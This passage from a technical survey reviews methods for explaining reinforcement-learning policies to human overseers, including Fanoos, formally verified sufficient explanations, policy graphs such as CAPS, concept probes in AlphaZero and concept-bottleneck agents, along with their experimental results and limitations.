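Those weights do not mean that the controller outputs a low torque 61 percent of the time when the cart is near its normal position. The answer does not include that figure, and Bayani and Mitsch explain that measuring how specific a predicate is would take considerable extra computation. The formal version of an answer is sound, but it also lacks a measure of specificity, so its words may cover many irrelevant cases.

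### Asking for more or less detail

When the user asked for a less abstract answer in that session, Fanoos returned 18 alternatives. One of them combined five conditions on the angle of the first pole, the rotation speeds of both poles, and the cart's speed and position. When asked for a more abstract answer to another question, Fanoos reduced 32 alternatives to three.

Fanoos has no built-in ranking of abstract and concrete words. When a user asks for a more or less abstract description, the program changes settings such as the size limit for boxes, then usually recomputes the boxes and describes them again. To make a description more abstract, it may also merge neighbouring boxes or accept less specific predicates. Users can exclude a predicate they find unhelpful. They can also return to an earlier answer and continue from there, which is useful when a request makes the answer worse.

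Bayani and Mitsch tested whether requests had the intended effect on the double-pendulum controller, which has seven inputs, and on a formula that predicts a computer's processor use from five measurements. The formula is not a policy, but Fanoos treats it the same way. A program simulated the user, asking random questions and then requesting less abstraction followed by more, or the reverse. More than 130 of these interactions produced several hundred answers.

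People had labelled each predicate as more abstract or less abstract, and Fanoos did not use the labels during the test. The table calls the two kinds "abstract" and "concrete" and gives the median change after each request:

| Measure | Pendulum, less abstraction | Pendulum, more abstraction | Processor use, less abstraction | Processor use, more abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +2 | −16 | +8,417.5 | −8,678 |
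| Alternatives in the answer | +2 | −2.5 | +7 | −7.5 |
| Uses of abstract predicates | +24 | −20 | +3 | −3 |
| Uses of concrete predicates | +68.5 | −86 | +20 | −21.5 |
| Abstract predicates as a share of all | −0.75 | +0.771 | −0.018 | +0.014 |
| Concrete predicates as a share of all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The box counts changed as intended, but this is weak evidence because a smaller size limit will almost always produce more boxes. The labels are a more independent check, and they gave mixed results. Requests for less abstraction increased the use of both abstract and concrete predicates, because the answers became longer. The share of abstract predicates changed as intended, strongly for the pendulum and barely for processor use, but the median share of concrete predicates did not change. Bayani and Mitsch are cautious about these figures because an answer made of abstract words is not necessarily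 abstract.

Successive answers had few predicates in common, which may matter more to an overseer than the more noticeable results. Bayani and Mitsch measured this overlap as a share of all the predicates in either answer. The median was 0.056 (about one in 18) for the pendulum and between 0.11 and 0.21 for processor use. They consider new wording appropriate because abstraction involves more than length. But someone who asks for more detail about a puzzling phrase may get an answer that no longer contains the phrase.

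No people took part in the tests, so they cannot show whether anyone understood the answers or judged the controller better because of them.

Another obstacle is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For the pendulum's seven inputs, halving boxes until every side is a quarter of the full range can produce up to 4⁷ (16,384) boxes. Continuing until every side is an eighth can produce up to 8⁷ (about 2.1 million). Fanoos avoids many of these boxes by splitting only where the question might apply, but a camera image has thousands of inputs.

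Someone also has to write the predicates in advance, or at least a procedure that generates them. There were 78 predicates for the pendulum and 60 for the processor model. When behaviour depends on something the predicates cannot express, the answer uses numerical ranges or a looser predicate.

The guarantees also hold only within the supplied input ranges, which for the processor model ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each measurement. They cover only single steps, describing which outputs the network can produce for given inputs. Bayani and Mitsch give the example of a car whose controller signals a hard stop on an icy road. Fanoos can describe the signal but not whether the car will stop, because that depends on the ice.

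An official certifying that the Mountain Car reaches its flag within 200 steps would therefore need more than Fanoos provides. Knowing how hard the network pushes in every box does not show where the car ends up. To prove that, the official would have to combine the network with the equations for position and velocity and follow the car from step to step, as Clarke and colleagues follow a chip from state to state.

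### The inputs that settle one decision

An overseer investigating an incident often starts by asking why the network made a particular decision. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) answer with a set of input features that is enough to determine the decision. They mostly study image classifiers, but a policy that chooses among a few actions also classifies its inputs.

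Let x be the input and S a set of its features. The set S is a sufficient explanation if the network gives the same answer for every input that agrees with x on S and differs from x by at most ε elsewhere. The complete input is always sufficient but explains nothing, so the aim is a minimal explanation, which stops being sufficient if any single feature is removed.

The standard way to find one is to start with all the features and try to drop them one by one. Each time, a verification program checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the answer. If they do, the feature is removed permanently, and otherwise it stays. An image of 784 pixels needs 784 checks, and each can be slow for a large network.

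A minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest. On images of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues got explanations averaging 153 pixels when they started by trying to drop the pixels the network was least sensitive to, and 231 when they went through the image in order. A pixel outside the explanation may still be relevant, because another order might have kept it.

To speed up the checks, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons that behave similarly. They keep track of the error this could cause, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the bottom of the chosen class's range is above the top of every other class's range, the original network must choose that class too. Any explanation that suffices for the smaller network therefore also suffices for the original.

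Their toy network has three input features, three hidden neurons and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), it gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it predicts class 2. Fixing features 2 and 3 at 1 and letting feature 1 vary between 0 and 1 gives the first two hidden neurons a range of 3 to 5 each and the third a range of 6 to 7. The class 1 score is the sum of the neurons' values with weights of 2, 1 and 1, so it lies between 2×3 + 3 + 6 = 15 and 2×5 + 5 + 7 = 22. The same calculation gives a class 2 score between 46 and 55. The ranges do not overlap, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient for the prediction.

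Merging all three hidden neurons gives them a common range of 3 to 7. Class 1 now lies between 4×3 = 12 and 4×7 = 28, which is still below class 2. Fixing only feature 3 has different results:

| Network | Features fixed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Is class 2 certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| All three neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
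| All three neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| First two neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

Feature 3 alone is enough in the original network, but this cannot be proved using the coarsest network. Separating the third neuron from the other two narrows the ranges enough for the proof. Bassan and colleagues simplify the merging in this example and warn that the simplified rule is not sound for every network. Their full method removes some neurons and adds to the next layer a range covering everything those neurons could contribute.

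The full procedure follows the same loop as the robot example. It starts with a network reduced to 10 percent of its neurons and tries to prove that a feature can be dropped. If the proof fails, it looks for an input that seems to change the answer and runs that input through the original network. If the answer changes there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the procedure restores another 10 percent of the neurons and tries again. Bassan and colleagues prove that this ends with the same explanation as the standard method, provided both try the features in the same order.

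They compared the two methods on 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the average number of pixels left in the explanation at a time limit, then the average time to finish:

| Images | Pixels in image | Time limit | Pixels left, standard | Pixels left, with merging | Time to finish, standard | Time to finish, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 100 s | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
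| Small photographs | 1,024 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Even with merging, explaining a traffic sign took almost three hours. That may be acceptable for investigating an accident, but it is too slow for deciding whether to stop a moving car. Anchors, a method that relies on random samples, took about a second or less per image, but at most 25 percent of its explanations in any collection were sufficient.

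Bassan and colleagues also explained a network that helps steer aircraft on the ground using images from a camera on the wing. On average, their explanations took 36 seconds to compute and contained 699 pixels. Earlier researchers had reported 8,815 seconds for the same type of network, though part of the difference may be due to different computers.

In Bassan and colleagues' method, the coarser network gives the longer explanation. In the toy example, the coarsest network needs two features and the finer one needs one. In Fanoos, by contrast, coarser boxes tend to give shorter answers. This is because Fanoos groups situations together, while Bassan and colleagues make the network itself less exact and compensate by fixing more features. A user who asked for more abstraction would see shorter text in Fanoos and a larger highlighted area in the other tool.

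Refinement is also easier to follow here than in Fanoos, because each step only removes features. The user can stop at any point and still have a sufficient explanation. However, an unfinished explanation may include many features that don't matter, so the user can conclude that its pixels are enough, but not that they are needed.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε, the most that the remaining pixels can change. ε was 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for the photographs. On the digits, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219, so a short explanation may come with a weak guarantee.

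A traffic-sign example shows how this can mislead. The pixels of the red ring around a sign dropped out of the explanation at the coarsest level, and Bassan and colleagues comment that the ring does not seem very important. The proof establishes only that tiny changes to those pixels cannot alter the network's answer while the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, so it does not cover a sign whose ring has faded or disappeared.

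### From one decision to a whole run

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and each affects the inputs of the next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends sufficient explanations to runs of several steps. An explanation lists features for each step, and fixing them must guarantee the whole sequence of actions, whatever values the rules of the environment allow the other features to take.

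Their toy network has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and fixing the third at 1 guarantees that the network outputs the first of its two actions. In a two-step run, the inputs are (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 0, 1). Explaining each step separately lists the third input twice. If the environment never changes the third input between steps, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so one feature explains both actions.

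Checking all the steps together requires a copy of the network for every step, which quickly becomes slow. The most successful alternative starts from contrastive examples, which are sets of inputs that could have led to a different action if changed. Every sufficient explanation must include at least one input from each set, because if it left out a whole set, those inputs could change and alter the action. The program collects the sets and finds the smallest group of inputs that includes at least one from each.

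A contrastive example can also be spurious. A different sensor reading at the sixth step might change the action there but be impossible after the first five. The program works backwards to check whether earlier steps could have produced that reading. Contrastive examples also help an overseer who has a foil in mind, meaning an alternative they expected, because they identify inputs that could have made the difference.

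The researchers tested the method on GridWorld, where an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid, and on a controller for TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. On GridWorld it took 39 seconds on average and produced explanations of seven features. Explaining each step separately took four seconds but produced explanations of 35 features. On TurtleBot the method averaged five features in 267 seconds, while explaining each step separately averaged 17 features in 77 seconds. Checking all the steps at once found a smallest explanation within the time limit in fewer than a third of runs on either task.

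In one eight-step GridWorld run, the agent received 64 input values, and five of them were enough to determine its whole path: some of the location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. An overseer could check five values by hand, which makes this one of the more practical explanations in this area. But it covers only one path, and the agent may behave quite differently from another starting point.

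The guarantee also depends on rules that someone has to supply. In GridWorld, for instance, the rules are that a move changes one coordinate by one square and leaves the target where it is. For TurtleBot, the researchers considered only runs in which every step except possibly the last is a turn on the spot, so each turn shifts the distance readings by one sensor. If a wheel slips and the robot turns less than the rules specify, the proof no longer applies.

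Looser rules would protect against this. A rule that allows for some slipping covers more possible runs, and an explanation that is sufficient for all of them is also sufficient for the real one. The explanation would be longer, though, because more features have to be fixed to rule out the extra possibilities. Explaining each step separately is the extreme case, with no rules about the environment, and on GridWorld it made the explanations five times as long.

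Network size remains the main barrier. The GridWorld networks had two layers of eight neurons and the TurtleBot networks two layers of 32. The 2025 method handles much larger networks, but only for one decision at a time, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

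## Policy graphs whose size the user can set

The proofs described so far cover single steps or single runs, mostly of small networks. A policy graph offers no proof, but it shows a whole policy in one diagram. Its nodes are abstract states, and its arrows show which actions the policy takes there and where they usually lead. Programs draw these graphs from recorded behaviour, so the size of the network hardly matters. Some programs let the user choose how many nodes to see.

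### Splitting where expected reward differs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from three things that training usually leaves behind: the policy, its value function, and a record of transitions (a state, the action taken and the next state). Each state is a list of yes-or-no features. Their program has four steps:

1. Discard transitions in which the current policy would act differently, and group the rest by action.
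2. Work out how important each feature is within each group.
3. Split the group that has the most important feature into states with and without that feature. Repeat until no importance is above a threshold ε.
4. Count the transitions between groups. If 30 of the 100 transitions that start in group A end in group B, the arrow from A to B gets a probability of 30 percent.

The importance of a feature in a group is

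|v₁ − v₀| × √(p₁ × p₀)

where v₁ and v₀ are the average values of the states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of such states. Suppose states with a feature are worth −10 on average and states without it −14. If half the states have the feature, its importance is 4 × √0.25 = 2. If one state in 100 has it, the importance is only about 0.4. With ε = 1, the program splits the first group and leaves the second alone, although the feature makes the same difference to the value in both. This measure, too, can therefore miss rare hazards.

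A higher ε would stop the splitting sooner and give a coarser graph. Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions.

The method takes fairly little computation. Each split settles one feature, so a transition passes through at most one split per feature, and the program recalculates the importance of every feature at each split. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of features and in proportion to the number of transitions.

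Topin and Veloso tested the method on a made-up production task, in which an agent assembles an item from parts that may need other parts first. In an example with eight items, one node covers the 32 of 128 unfinished states in which the agent has items 2 and 3. In all 32, the agent makes item 1, the final product. They then varied the size of the task from 32 states to more than a billion, and the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

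The graphs were also used to predict actions several steps ahead. The predictions were always right when actions had fixed results, but when results were random, they got steadily worse the further ahead they went. An arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a node, and the graph does not record which of those states the agent is in.

The robot with six waypoints shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the record includes runs that start at waypoint 4, and the three corridor waypoints appear equally often. A third of the steps from the corridor then lead to the lobby, a third stay in the corridor and a third lead to the stairs. A robot that starts in the lobby never reaches the stairs, but anyone who follows the arrows from the lobby will conclude that it eventually must.

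### A tree with adjustable depth

Liu and colleagues argue that users should control the size of an explanation, and they built CAPS to allow this. CAPS records fewer than 500 steps. For each step, it stores the state, action, next state, the state's value and the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures the uncertainty in the policy's choice of action.

CAPS then adds evenly spread artificial points and trains a decision tree to tell the real data from the artificial. The tree's splits separate crowded regions from empty ones, and each crowded region becomes an abstract state. Because the data include actions and values, states that the policy treats alike tend to fall in the same abstract state.

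Cutting the tree off at a shallower depth gives fewer, larger groups. Each finer group lies inside a coarser one, which Rosas's method does not guarantee, so an overseer can see how a node divides as the depth increases. But the depth applies to the whole tree, so an overseer who adds a level to understand one node may also split nodes that were already clear.

For users who don't want to choose, CAPS picks the depth with the lowest score:

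value error + mean action entropy + α × number of nodes

The value error measures how well the arrows predict what follows. For each node, CAPS compares the average value of its states with the discounted average value of the nodes its arrows lead to, then squares the difference. This error and the entropy both tend to fall as the graph grows, so the penalty α limits its growth.

Here is an invented example with three depths:

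| Depth | Nodes | Value error | Mean entropy | Score, α = 0.05 | Score, α = 0.10 | Score, α = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.50 | **3.70** |
| 3 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.45 | **1.80** | 3.90 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.30 | **1.30** | 1.90 | 5.50 |

The lowest penalty selects the deepest tree and the highest penalty the shallowest. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 adds five nodes and lowers the sum of the two errors by 0.40, or 0.08 per node, so the depth-4 tree is preferable only if α is below 0.08.

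The number α has no natural meaning for a user, because the score adds quantities in different units. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the value error by 100 and so favour a deeper tree, even though the best behaviour would stay the same. A slider labelled "number of nodes" would probably be easier to understand.

*CODEX* (2023) proposes a similar slider for summaries that group short text tags describing states and events in a game. Users could adjust the minimum group size to make the summary coarser or finer. With a minimum of ten tags per group, the method sorted 145 tags from one episode of a simple grid game into nine groups.

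### Words on the nodes

The user supplies the predicates for CAPS. Mountain Car has five for position, such as "high up on the left slope", and five for velocity, such as "moving right quickly". The user also groups the predicates into sets in which only one can be true at a time.

When several predicates are common enough in a node to appear in its label, CAPS joins those from the same set with "or". It joins predicates from different sets with "and" if they tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or".

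CAPS forms the groups before it labels them, so a poor choice of predicates cannot lower a graph's fidelity. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, prefer to define the groups with predicates that people write, so whoever writes the predicates also determines the size of the graph. They think reliability and interpretability tend to conflict, and suggest revising the predicates when the balance is wrong. They also warn that automatic splits can fall at arbitrary thresholds that mean little to people. This problem is milder in CAPS, whose labels use familiar words but may not match the boundaries of its groups.

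The CAPS graph for Mountain Car includes the behaviour at the top of the left slope that the description "push the way the car is already moving" leaves out. In the node "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly", the car always stops accelerating, and it needs about 47 more steps to finish.

CAPS always marks in red, as critical, the tenth of nodes where the policy is most certain of its action, so a ten-node graph gets about one red node whether the task has many dangerous moments or none. A red node can also leave the policy's action unclear. If the policy always goes left in half of a node's states and always goes right in the other half, it is certain in every state, so the node may be red even though its arrows show an even split. An overseer would see that the choice matters there, but not which action the policy will take.

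An overseer can also use CAPS to see what might happen if the agent took a different action (a foil) in a critical state. CAPS forces the agent to take that action, lets the policy continue from there, and reports the number of steps to the goal and the estimated probability of failure. Training the separate network that estimates this probability takes about 100,000 samples, far more than the 500 steps used to build the graph.

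### How well people read the graphs

Liu and colleagues compared the fidelity of CAPS with that of two other methods for making policy graphs, Topin and Veloso's and a 2016 method by Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben-Zrihem and Shie Mannor. They tested all three on Blackjack, Taxi, Mountain Car and two grid worlds. CAPS matched or beat the other two on every task except Cliffworld, a grid with a cliff along one edge. The policy there was so regular that Topin and Veloso's method could memorise the action for each state.

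Liu and colleagues tested whether people could use the graphs by showing 163 crowd workers one still picture each from Mountain Car. Three groups were also given a graph. They had to find the node that matched the picture and then, after learning the right node, predict what the car would do next. A fourth group had no graph and made only the prediction.

| Graph | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
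|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger difference, 80 percent for CAPS against 10 percent for the next best method. An earlier paper on the same study, *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022), shows that these figures cover only the 20 workers in each group who took longest to answer. The results for all workers, 70 and 16 percent, are the ones to use.

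The group without a graph did far worse than chance, since guessing among three actions would be right about a third of the time. These workers had the wrong idea about the car rather than no idea. Liu and colleagues chose the task because its solution is counter-intuitive, so a graph may help less where a policy does what people expect.

The study cannot show that CAPS found a better level of abstraction, because only the CAPS graphs had verbal labels. Finding a node labelled "on the left slope and moving left slowly" is much easier than finding an unlabelled circle. The results for the second question are slightly more informative, because by then everyone knew the right node. CAPS still did much better, but the graphs also differed in layout and grouping, so the reason is unclear.

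Liu and colleagues ran a better test, in which they gave people labelled CAPS graphs of different sizes. They report that the size their score selected offered the best combination of comprehension and low entropy. Of the people who found the right node, at least 90 percent also chose the right action. These results support choosing a moderate size for people who know nothing about the policy. But each person saw a fixed graph, so the results don't show that people gain from changing the size themselves.

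In a second study, students read a CAPS graph, answered three questions about it and then asked the tool up to three "what if" questions. The abstract's claim that 68.2 percent became more confident is also higher than the tables support. In Mountain Car, confidence rose for 21 of 44 students (47.7 percent) and fell for 18.2 percent. In a grid world, it rose for 15 of 51 (29.4 percent) and fell for 19.6 percent.

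Students whose confidence rose had answered more accurately. In Mountain Car, 95 percent of them correctly said how many steps the agent would need, compared with 60 percent of those whose confidence stayed the same. But the students answered before asking their "what if" questions, so the study cannot show that the questions improved anyone's understanding.

### Teams of agents

A team's policy graph grows quickly as the team gets larger, because each node has to describe every member. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) builds one graph for a whole team, and the user's predicates set its level of abstraction. Six predicates for each of three rescue robots allow 262,144 combinations. The trained team reached only 63 of them, but the graph of those 63 still had 577 arrows. The graph for five robots had 839 nodes.

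The researchers therefore show only the most probable path through the graph, as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. In one example, a drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, then two ground robots remove an obstacle, and then the drone puts out a fire. In a study with 116 people, participants answered on average 1.8 of two questions correctly with the chart, but only 0.9 with an animation of the same path. Leaving out the individual moves seems to have helped, though a still chart is also easier to consult than an animation.

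The most probable path may still be uncommon. The three-robot path has eight states and therefore seven transitions. If each transition had a probability of 80 percent, the team would follow the whole path in about 21 percent of runs.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain the policies of teams whose agents act separately, each seeing only its own surroundings. The order of the agents' tasks is often uncertain. The paper introduces diagrams with one node per task, labelled with the agents that did it, and an arrow only where one task had to come before another. To build each diagram, a program lists each agent's tasks in order, merges the tasks that agents share, and removes any arrow that a longer route already implies.

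With nine agents in a rescue task, these diagrams had 8 nodes, while CAPS-style graphs of the individual agents had 534 in total. In a warehouse with four agents, the figures were 20 and 1,274. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each small diagram covers one episode and the large graphs cover 100. In the rescue task, each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram, so an overseer who looked at one would know about only one episode.

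In a study of the summaries, twenty participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 of six questions with the new method and 3.1 with the separate graphs. They rated the new summaries higher for completeness, but not significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction or trust. They saw the new summaries as a table of assignments and a list of rules about order, covering the three most frequent plans, so the results provide little evidence about the diagrams themselves.

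### Grouping states by where the policy is heading

CAPS tries to give each node a single clear action. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) think this can be too detailed for people to see the overall plan. Their method, in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, groups states into meta-states by how the policy moves between them, regardless of which actions it takes.

The program finds the most probable path between each pair of states. It puts states in the same meta-state if the policy is likely to go from one to the other, and also favours states that lie on many paths out of the group. Within each meta-state, it then picks a few strategic states that are far apart and lie on many outgoing paths. These serve as intermediate goals.

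In a grid with four rooms, the meta-states match the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doors. A decision tree that groups positions by action spreads its groups across all four rooms, as does the compression method of Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, which was designed to save information rather than to be readable.

Many games have too many states for this, so the program considers only those within a few moves of the current one (six in a game with a locked door and eight in a small version of Pac-Man). The explanation then covers only the near future.

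Luss and colleagues asked people whether a Pac-Man policy was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost. Across the 32 analysed responses, participants were significantly more accurate when shown strategic states than when shown a picture of the decision tree's rules. They marked fewer than 5 percent of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25 percent of the decision-tree explanations.

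The question suited the method, since strategic states are about goals. They would be less useful to someone predicting the next move, because a policy may go up, left and right within a single room. An overseer may therefore need to change the basis for the groups as well as their size, and a depth setting like that of CAPS doesn't let them change the basis.

### Short records, loose labels and large graphs

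A policy graph shows only recorded behaviour. McCalmone and colleagues point out that their graph of a pole-balancing policy has no node for a fallen pole, because the agent never failed during the recorded steps. The missing node therefore doesn't show that the policy cannot fail.

The probabilities on the arrows are also estimated from few observations. With 500 steps and ten nodes, each node gets about 50 visits on average. If the policy takes an unusual action in 2 percent of visits to a node, and visits are independent, there is about a 36 percent chance that the action is missing from the graph.

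Longer recordings help, but a logic solver can find transitions that no recorded run included, as long as someone can write the policy and its environment as formulas. Saulières describes a 2022 method that groups states by predicates and uses such a solver to work out the graph's arrows.

The labels also lose information. One of Liu and colleagues' labels for a pole-balancing node describes an upright pole on a cart that may be moving in either direction and may be on the left or in the middle. The reader cannot tell which of the four combinations of direction and position occur, or how often. A predicate that holds in only a few of a node's states does not appear in the label.

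Coarser graphs make this worse, because a larger group usually contains more varied states, so its label needs more uses of "or". The CAPS score penalizes the number of nodes but not the length of their labels. A user who asks for a simpler graph may therefore get fewer nodes with longer, vaguer labels.

A graph's size in a large environment depends on how repetitive the behaviour is. Topin and Veloso's graphs stayed compact with a billion states because the policy took the same action in many of them. The team graphs grew large because the agents combined their tasks in many ways. Continuous actions are another difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that each arrow needs a specific action, and that dividing a continuous action into a few ranges can lose a lot of information.

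*ATA* (2025) trains the policy itself so that its states fall into clean groups. This raised fidelity by up to 26.63 percent over the best earlier method while keeping rewards competitive, and improved people's predictions by 35.7 percent on average. The method requires control over training, so it is useful to a developer who can still change the training but not to an overseer who has to judge a finished policy.

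## Describing behaviour in human concepts

A developer who controls training can go further than ATA and build a policy that acts only on concepts, which are features people can name, such as "the door is open". An overseer who has only the finished policy can instead search its network for concepts people already use.

### Reading concepts off a trained network

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its network. They used probes, which are simple formulas that predict a concept from the network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a position). For a concept such as "the player to move has both bishops", the method has five steps:

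1. Collect up to 100,000 positions from human games and use ordinary code to work out whether each one contains the concept.
2. Run the positions through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Give each activation a weight so that the weighted sum predicts the concept, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.
4. Test the formula on new positions.
5. Repeat this for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in training.

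The probe's weights form a concept vector, a direction in activation space. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the concept being present.

For many concepts, the probes were much more accurate on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network. Their accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers.

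A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but the network may not use it. For example, probes could recover imbalance, a measure used by the chess program Stockfish, from AlphaZero's early layers. Yet when McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions from six Stockfish measures, imbalance received almost no weight. An overseer who relied on the probe alone to describe AlphaZero as weighing imbalance would probably have been wrong.

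A better test is to change a concept inside the network and observe the effect. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) did this with a team of agents that won all its battles in a video game. Holding any one of three concepts off or on cut the win rate to between 0 and 70 percent. Each setting was tested for only ten episodes, but the largest drops are too big to be due to chance.

### Policies that act only on named concepts

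A concept bottleneck splits a policy into two parts. The first turns the raw input, such as a camera image, into a list of concepts, and the second chooses an action using only that list.

An overseer can correct the concept values that a policy acts on. Suppose a delivery robot uses the concepts "person ahead", "path blocked" and "carrying a load". Its predictor fails to detect someone in a dark coat and sets "person ahead" to 0, so the robot drives on. If the overseer changes the 0 to 1, the policy receives the same list as if the predictor had detected the person, and the robot brakes.

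An overseer can make only a few such corrections while a robot is moving. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in classifiers, limits how many concepts a user corrects and starts with those most likely to change the output.

Overseers can also remove a concept altogether. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for nine Atari games. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. With some human guidance about which concepts to use and what to reward, the agents matched or beat ordinary networks on every game.

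In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, the tree showed that an agent trained without this guidance followed the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99 percent. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the agent and an ordinary network played no better than chance. Heat maps of what influenced the network's actions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made its behaviour look sensible. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play both versions of the game.

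The number of concepts limits how fine the description can be. With k yes-or-no concepts, it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ abstract states, so ten concepts allow up to 1,024. Adding a concept only splits existing groups of states, as an extra level of the tree does in CAPS. Many combinations never occur, though. With 228 candidate concepts for Pong, Raman and colleagues found only 1,951 combinations in 200,000 steps.

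The breadth of the concepts also matters. "The ball is above the paddle" covers many combinations of ball and paddle positions, and a tree without that concept needs many tests to express the same thing. Removing relational concepts like this one made Delfosse and colleagues' tree-based agents perform worse on six of the nine games.

A concept bottleneck makes the inputs to a decision readable, but the step from those inputs to an action may not be. Delfosse and colleagues use a decision tree for this step, while one of Raman and colleagues' policies for the game Boxing passes the concepts through layers of 512 and 256 neurons. An overseer could see which concepts that policy received but not how it combined them.

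### Choosing which concepts to keep

Raman and colleagues treat a set of concepts as a state abstraction, in which states with the same list of answers form one group. A concept matters for decisions if removing it would merge states that need different actions. If π\*(s) is the best action in state s, and g(s) is the list of answers for that state, a good set of concepts satisfies this condition:

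if π\*(s) ≠ π\*(s′), then g(s) ≠ g(s′)

They illustrate this with four states in a circle, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 for every step it spends in state 1 or 3. It may use only one concept. The rewards below are averages over the four starting states, and a discount factor of 0.9 reproduces them:

| Concept | Groups | Best policy with that concept | Average total reward |
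|---|---|---|---|
| The number is even | {1, 3} and {2, 4} | Stay in 1 and 3, move from 2 and 4 | 9.5 |
| The number is divisible by three | {3} and {1, 2, 4} | Stay in 3, move right from the others | 9.1 |

An agent that sees the exact state also earns 9.5, so an agent that knows only whether the number is even loses no reward. Divisibility by three groups state 1, where the agent should stay, with states 2 and 4, where it should move. The agent therefore leaves state 1 even though it is already earning the reward there. The two concepts are equally simple to express, so comparing their lengths doesn't show which is better.

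For larger tasks, Raman and colleagues use an algorithm that picks at most k concepts from a list of candidates. It minimises

Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

over all pairs of states. D is the largest difference between the two states' action values, and Y is 1 if the pair counts as separated and 0 if not. The full version has three further rules:

- A pair can count as separated only if at least one chosen concept has different answers for the two states.
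- A pair can count as separated only if every pair with a larger D does too.
- Among pairs where the policy takes different actions, at least a share ρ must count as separated.

The problem is NP-hard, but the algorithm took less than ten minutes on every task they tried.

Raman and colleagues prove that the full version with ρ = 0 minimizes the largest difference within any group. The proof doesn't cover the version they used in their experiments, where they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the rule about larger differences, which they found too strict.

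The change could matter for rare dangers. Suppose there is room for only one concept. Concept A separates one dangerous pair with a difference of 8, and concept B separates ten harmless pairs with a difference of 1 each. The unseparated differences total 10 with A and 8 with B. Ignoring the ρ rule, the version used in the experiments picks B and merges the dangerous pair, while the version with the proof picks A.

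The researchers tested their algorithm on five tasks, each time keeping a quarter of the candidates. They compared it with choosing concepts at random, by how much they vary, or by how well they account for differences in action values. The table shows how much more reward it earned than the best of these alternatives:

| Task | Concepts always accurate | Imperfect concepts, half of them corrected |
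|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 159% | 40% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | No gain | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Dosing insulin | 44% | Not tested |

The insulin task uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes, though the paper presents it as a real-world healthcare environment. The task's concepts are thresholds on six numbers, such as blood glucose and how fast it is changing, and the predictors identified them correctly every time. The result therefore does not show how well the method would work with faulty sensors or real patients.

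A program made the corrections by choosing half of the concepts at random and making them perfectly accurate. A person would have to notice each mistake in time and correct it accurately. The researchers also stopped training early on every task except the pole, to leave more mistakes to correct.

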